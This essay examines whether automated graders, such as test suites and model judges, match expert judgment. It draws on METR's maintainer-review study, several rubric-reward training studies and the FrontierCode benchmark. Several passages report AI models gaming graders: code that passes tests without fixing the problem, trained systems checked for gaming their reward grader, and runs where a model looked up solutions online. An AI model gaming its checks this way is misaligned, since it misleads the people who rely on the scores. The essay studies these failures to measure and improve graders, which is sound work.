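METR studied whether maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a software project, would accept fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each fix by running the project's tests. It recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

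The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's per-model counts add up to 265 changes that had passed the tests. The other 31 are apparently failed changes that METR used to check whether the tests reject good work. The tests did so on only one of 27 problems, so METR counted every failed change as one the maintainers would reject.

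The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. METR told them that some changes came from people, but not which ones. They may still have guessed which were AI-written, since AI-written code has recognizable patterns. METR also spread different fixes for the same problem over separate rounds, and found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw a problem again.

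The conditions slightly favored the models because METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, although a real project would normally expect a change to include tests.

### Why 68% counts as full marks

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ.

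Suppose the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes. That looks like failure two times out of three, but nobody could expect the model to reach 100% when merged human code reaches 68%. METR therefore divides one rate by the other:

$$\text{normalized acceptance} = \frac{a}{h} = \frac{0.34}{0.68} = 50\%$$

Here $a$ is the share of the model's changes that maintainers accept and $h$ is the share of human changes they accept.

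The division assumes that maintainers reject good work by mistake but never accept bad work by mistake. If they accept bad changes with probability $b$, and all the human changes were good, the share of the model's changes that are good is

$$g = \frac{a - b}{h - b}$$

This gives the same 50% when $b$ is zero, but 41% when $b$ is 10%. Lenient reviewers therefore make the normalized figure too high. A team could estimate $b$ by slipping in a few changes with known faults.

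### How large the gap was

Averaged over the five models, the test pass rate was 24.2 points higher than the normalized maintainer acceptance rate (standard error 2.7). Without normalization, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that fixes passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after normalization. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes, even after the adjustment for noise.

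The gap is clearly there, but the standard error understates the uncertainty in its size because it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points.

Maintainers rejected changes mainly because the changes didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, reporting on the study, stresses that many rejections were for basic functional errors and not only for style. The mix of reasons also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where a change passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5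 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

A grader has clearly failed if it passes code with a functional error. Passing code with poor style is a failure only if someone takes a pass to mean that the code is ready to use, as people often do when they read a benchmark score. According to METR, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when tests judge the code, but that figure falls to about 8 minutes when maintainers judge it.

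### Is the gap widening?

For a leading indicator, the trend matters more than the level. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalized acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5, which is suggestive but could easily be chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −20 to 28. The gap between test scores and acceptance widened by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest, but narrowed by 12 points a year on scikit-learn.

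Without normalization, the gap widened by 15.5 points a year, with a standard error of 4.6, but some of that widening came from rising test scores alone. Suppose every AI change that passed the tests was as good as merged human code. Maintainers would accept 68% of those changes, so the raw gap would be 32% of the test score. As test scores rose from about a third of the problems to two thirds, the gap would roughly double, from 10 to 21 points, even though the grader was as reliable as before. A team that tracks this gap over time should normalize it.

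METR also cautions against reading the gap as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers had revised their merged changes in response to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the 24-point gap applies to models from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers' standards may also shift as they review more AI-written code.

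### From test suites to model graders

The grader in METR's study is a test suite, so the result is not direct evidence about model graders, which can be biased toward a confident tone or text from their own model family. But METR's design works for any grader, because it uses only the work that passed and doesn't depend on how the grader reached its verdict. METR suspects that similar lessons apply to GDPval-AA, where model graders do the scoring.

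A law firm could run the study on memos. The human baseline would be memos that partners had approved and sent to clients, put in the same template as the model's memos with the names removed. Since a model grader usually returns a score, the firm has to decide in advance which score counts as a pass. It should also send the experts a good number of memos that the grader failed, because a rubric may well reject a good memo that takes an unexpected approach. METR could nearly skip this step because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes.

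With $n$ model memos and $m$ human ones, the standard error of normalized acceptance is roughly

$$\frac{a}{h}\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{n\,a} + \frac{1-h}{m\,h}}$$

If lawyers accept 34 of 100 model memos and 34 of 50 human ones, normalized acceptance is 50%, give or take 17 points. If each review takes 109 minutes, as in GDPval, reviewing these 150 memos once would take about 270 hours. From a study of this size, a firm can learn that its grader passes a lot of bad work, but not whether the problem has grown by five points since last year.

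### Experts compare a model before and after training

METR tested finished models, but to find out whether training against a model grader produced real gains, experts have to compare the model's work from before and after the training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They used a model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. They then trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write plans, using a frozen copy of it as the grader. The reward was the share of criteria the plan met, minus a penalty if the plan ran past 750 words.

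Twenty-five machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours.

| What the experts judged | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
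| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model 31 times and the original twice. The average overall score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

The losses on clarity and feasibility matter most for anyone who relies on graders. During training, the training grader's scores for cost and effort efficiency rose, while those of a stronger outside grader, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. The experts later agreed with Claude's scores, making this a rare case in which a gap between a training grader and a stronger one predicted expert judgment.

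Claude was much less reliable on individual plans. It agreed with the majority of experts about which plan was better only 50% of the time (kappa 0.08). GPT-5 agreed 75% of the time (kappa 0.44), and a majority vote of three graders reached a kappa of 0.30. An outside grader can apparently detect a broad change in a model's work and still do little better than chance at choosing between two examples of that work. This matters because Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to decide when to stop training.

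The experts reviewed plans from step 100, produced by a model that another grader had already vetted. Claude's overall score stopped following the training grader's soon after, at about step 120. The experts saw no plans from later steps, where the training grader's scores kept rising and Claude's did not. Showing them plans from steps 100 and 200 would have tested directly whether the scores diverged because the plans had stopped improving.

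Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical research goals but had no experts review the results. GPT-5 preferred the trained medical model in 61% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 69%, while Claude preferred it in only 29%. These figures can't show which grader is right. Goel and colleagues add that a company training a frontier model would need experts even to decide when to stop training, because it has no stronger grader to use.

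### A medical model that physicians preferred

The strongest result so far comes from Google DeepMind's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations with another model playing the patient. Some patients revealed a key fact, such as the name of a blood pressure drug that was making their lips swell, only if the doctor asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each consultation on diagnosis, treatment plan, communication and other aspects.

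Board-certified physicians then compared the trained and original models on 97 clinician-written cases, without being told which model was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and the original in 10.3%. The trained model's largest advantage was in gathering information (90.7%). Its treatment plan was safer in 42.3% of cases and less safe in 3.1%. The physicians saw no significant difference in made-up facts.

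This contrasts with the medical runs in which trained models wrote longer answers with more errors. One reason may be that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the true diagnosis in front of it, and graders do best when they have the answer. The reward also included a heavy penalty for harm. The clinical scores added up to at most 3 points, and recommending something dangerous for the patient subtracted 3, so one such mistake cancelled a perfect clinical score. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined gave far less weight to avoiding errors.

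The physicians' preference shows that they thought the trained model was better than the original, not that they would trust it with a patient. According to Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a separate test with deliberately difficult patients, the trained model still missed warning signs in 31.5% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the original. Neither this study nor the one on research plans mixed in human work as METR did, so neither shows how close its trained model came to a professional standard.

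Longer consultations may also have appealed more to reviewers than they would to patients. The typical consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns during training, and the physicians read transcripts instead of sitting through the questions. Oncologists who reviewed another 100 cases noted that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis.

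### Picking the best of four

A developer can also use a grader to choose among finished answers, which is a mild form of optimizing against it. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of each deliverable and a GPT-5 grader pick the best. They also let the model fetch material from the web and gave it a long new prompt with instructions to turn its files into images, inspect them and fix any formatting faults.

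Human experts preferred the results 5 percentage points more often. The better formatting is easy to trace to the prompt. The share of runs in which the model looked at its own files rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Patwardhan and colleagues credit the 5 points to prompting, but they changed all three things at once, so the grader's contribution could be anything from a small loss to most of the gain.

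A rough calculation suggests that the grader missed much of the possible gain. GPT-5 won about 39% of its comparisons with professionals. If its four attempts succeeded or failed independently, at least one would win 86% of the time, and a perfect grader would pick it. The real ceiling is much lower, because the model will often fail again at a task it has failed once. Even so, a gain of 5 points from all three changes is small. To isolate the grader's contribution, experts could compare its pick with a random one of the same four attempts, with the prompt and web access held fixed.

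### Why expert review is rare

Most training studies check their graders with other model graders. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses two other model graders to test whether the trained system gamed the one it was trained on. Wang and colleagues considered constant human feedback during training infeasible, and two of them graded the answers from 24 checks by hand. Their scores differed from the automated grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found only three healthcare studies that used a model grader in training, and none showed that patients did better.

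Five recent studies had people compare a trained model's work with something else:

| Study | What people compared | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Research plans before and after training, 100 goals | 25 machine learning experts | Trained model preferred 70% of the time |
| Liévin and colleagues | Consultations before and after training, 97 cases | Board-certified physicians | Trained model preferred in 87.6% of cases |
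| *ActReview* (2026) | Peer reviews by the trained model and three other systems, 200 papers or excerpts | Human evaluators | Win rates of 54.5% to 77.3% on one of two tasks |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) | Research reports by the trained model and a similar one, 30 pairs | Three evaluators per pair | Modest lead for the trained model |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) | Answers before and after training, 150 pairs | People without special expertise | Trained model preferred in 50.7% of pairs, original in 8.7% |

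Only Goel and colleagues and Liévin and colleagues had experts compare the same model before and after training. *ActReview* and *DEEPRUBRIC* compared the trained model with different systems, so a win could come from a better starting model rather than from training. A test with 30 pairs can reliably detect only a preference of about 75% or more, and *DEEPRUBRIC* presents its result only as a check on the direction of the preference.

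All five studies favored the trained model, but they can't show how often gains against a grader turn out to be false. Researchers tend to pay for human review once, at the end, for the version they already believe is their best, as Goel and colleagues did because of the cost. Runs that went wrong therefore rarely reach an expert.

### Writing the experts' standards into the grader

If maintainers reject code that passes the tests, benchmark designers can build the maintainers' reasons into the grader. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a benchmark that does this in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

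For each task, the maintainer listed what a change must do before they would merge it. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them would not be merged and scores zero. The others add weighted points for qualities such as readability.

Programs check as much as possible. They run the project's tests and confirm that the change touches only the files it needs to. They also run the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. A model grader checks what programs can't, such as whether the code follows the project's style.

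One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same either way, so an ordinary test would pass it. The maintainer had made this a blocker, because if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

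Lu and colleagues also tested their own grader. Each maintainer wrote deliberately lazy or wrong solutions that might pass and correct but unusual ones that might fail, then revised the criteria. They report 81% fewer misclassified solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, an established coding benchmark. At launch in June 2026, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also gives zero to runs in which the model looked up the solution online.

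In METR's baseline, maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had once merged, so a list of blockers from one maintainer partly records that person's taste. The list also covers only the faults that its writer thought of, and new models may make new ones. The model grader that judges style needs the same checks as any other. Cognition could test all of this at once by giving maintainers who didn't write the criteria a mix of changes that pass FrontierCode and merged human changes. If the maintainers accepted both at about the same rate, a passing score would mean that the code is fit to merge, as the benchmark's name for that score implies.
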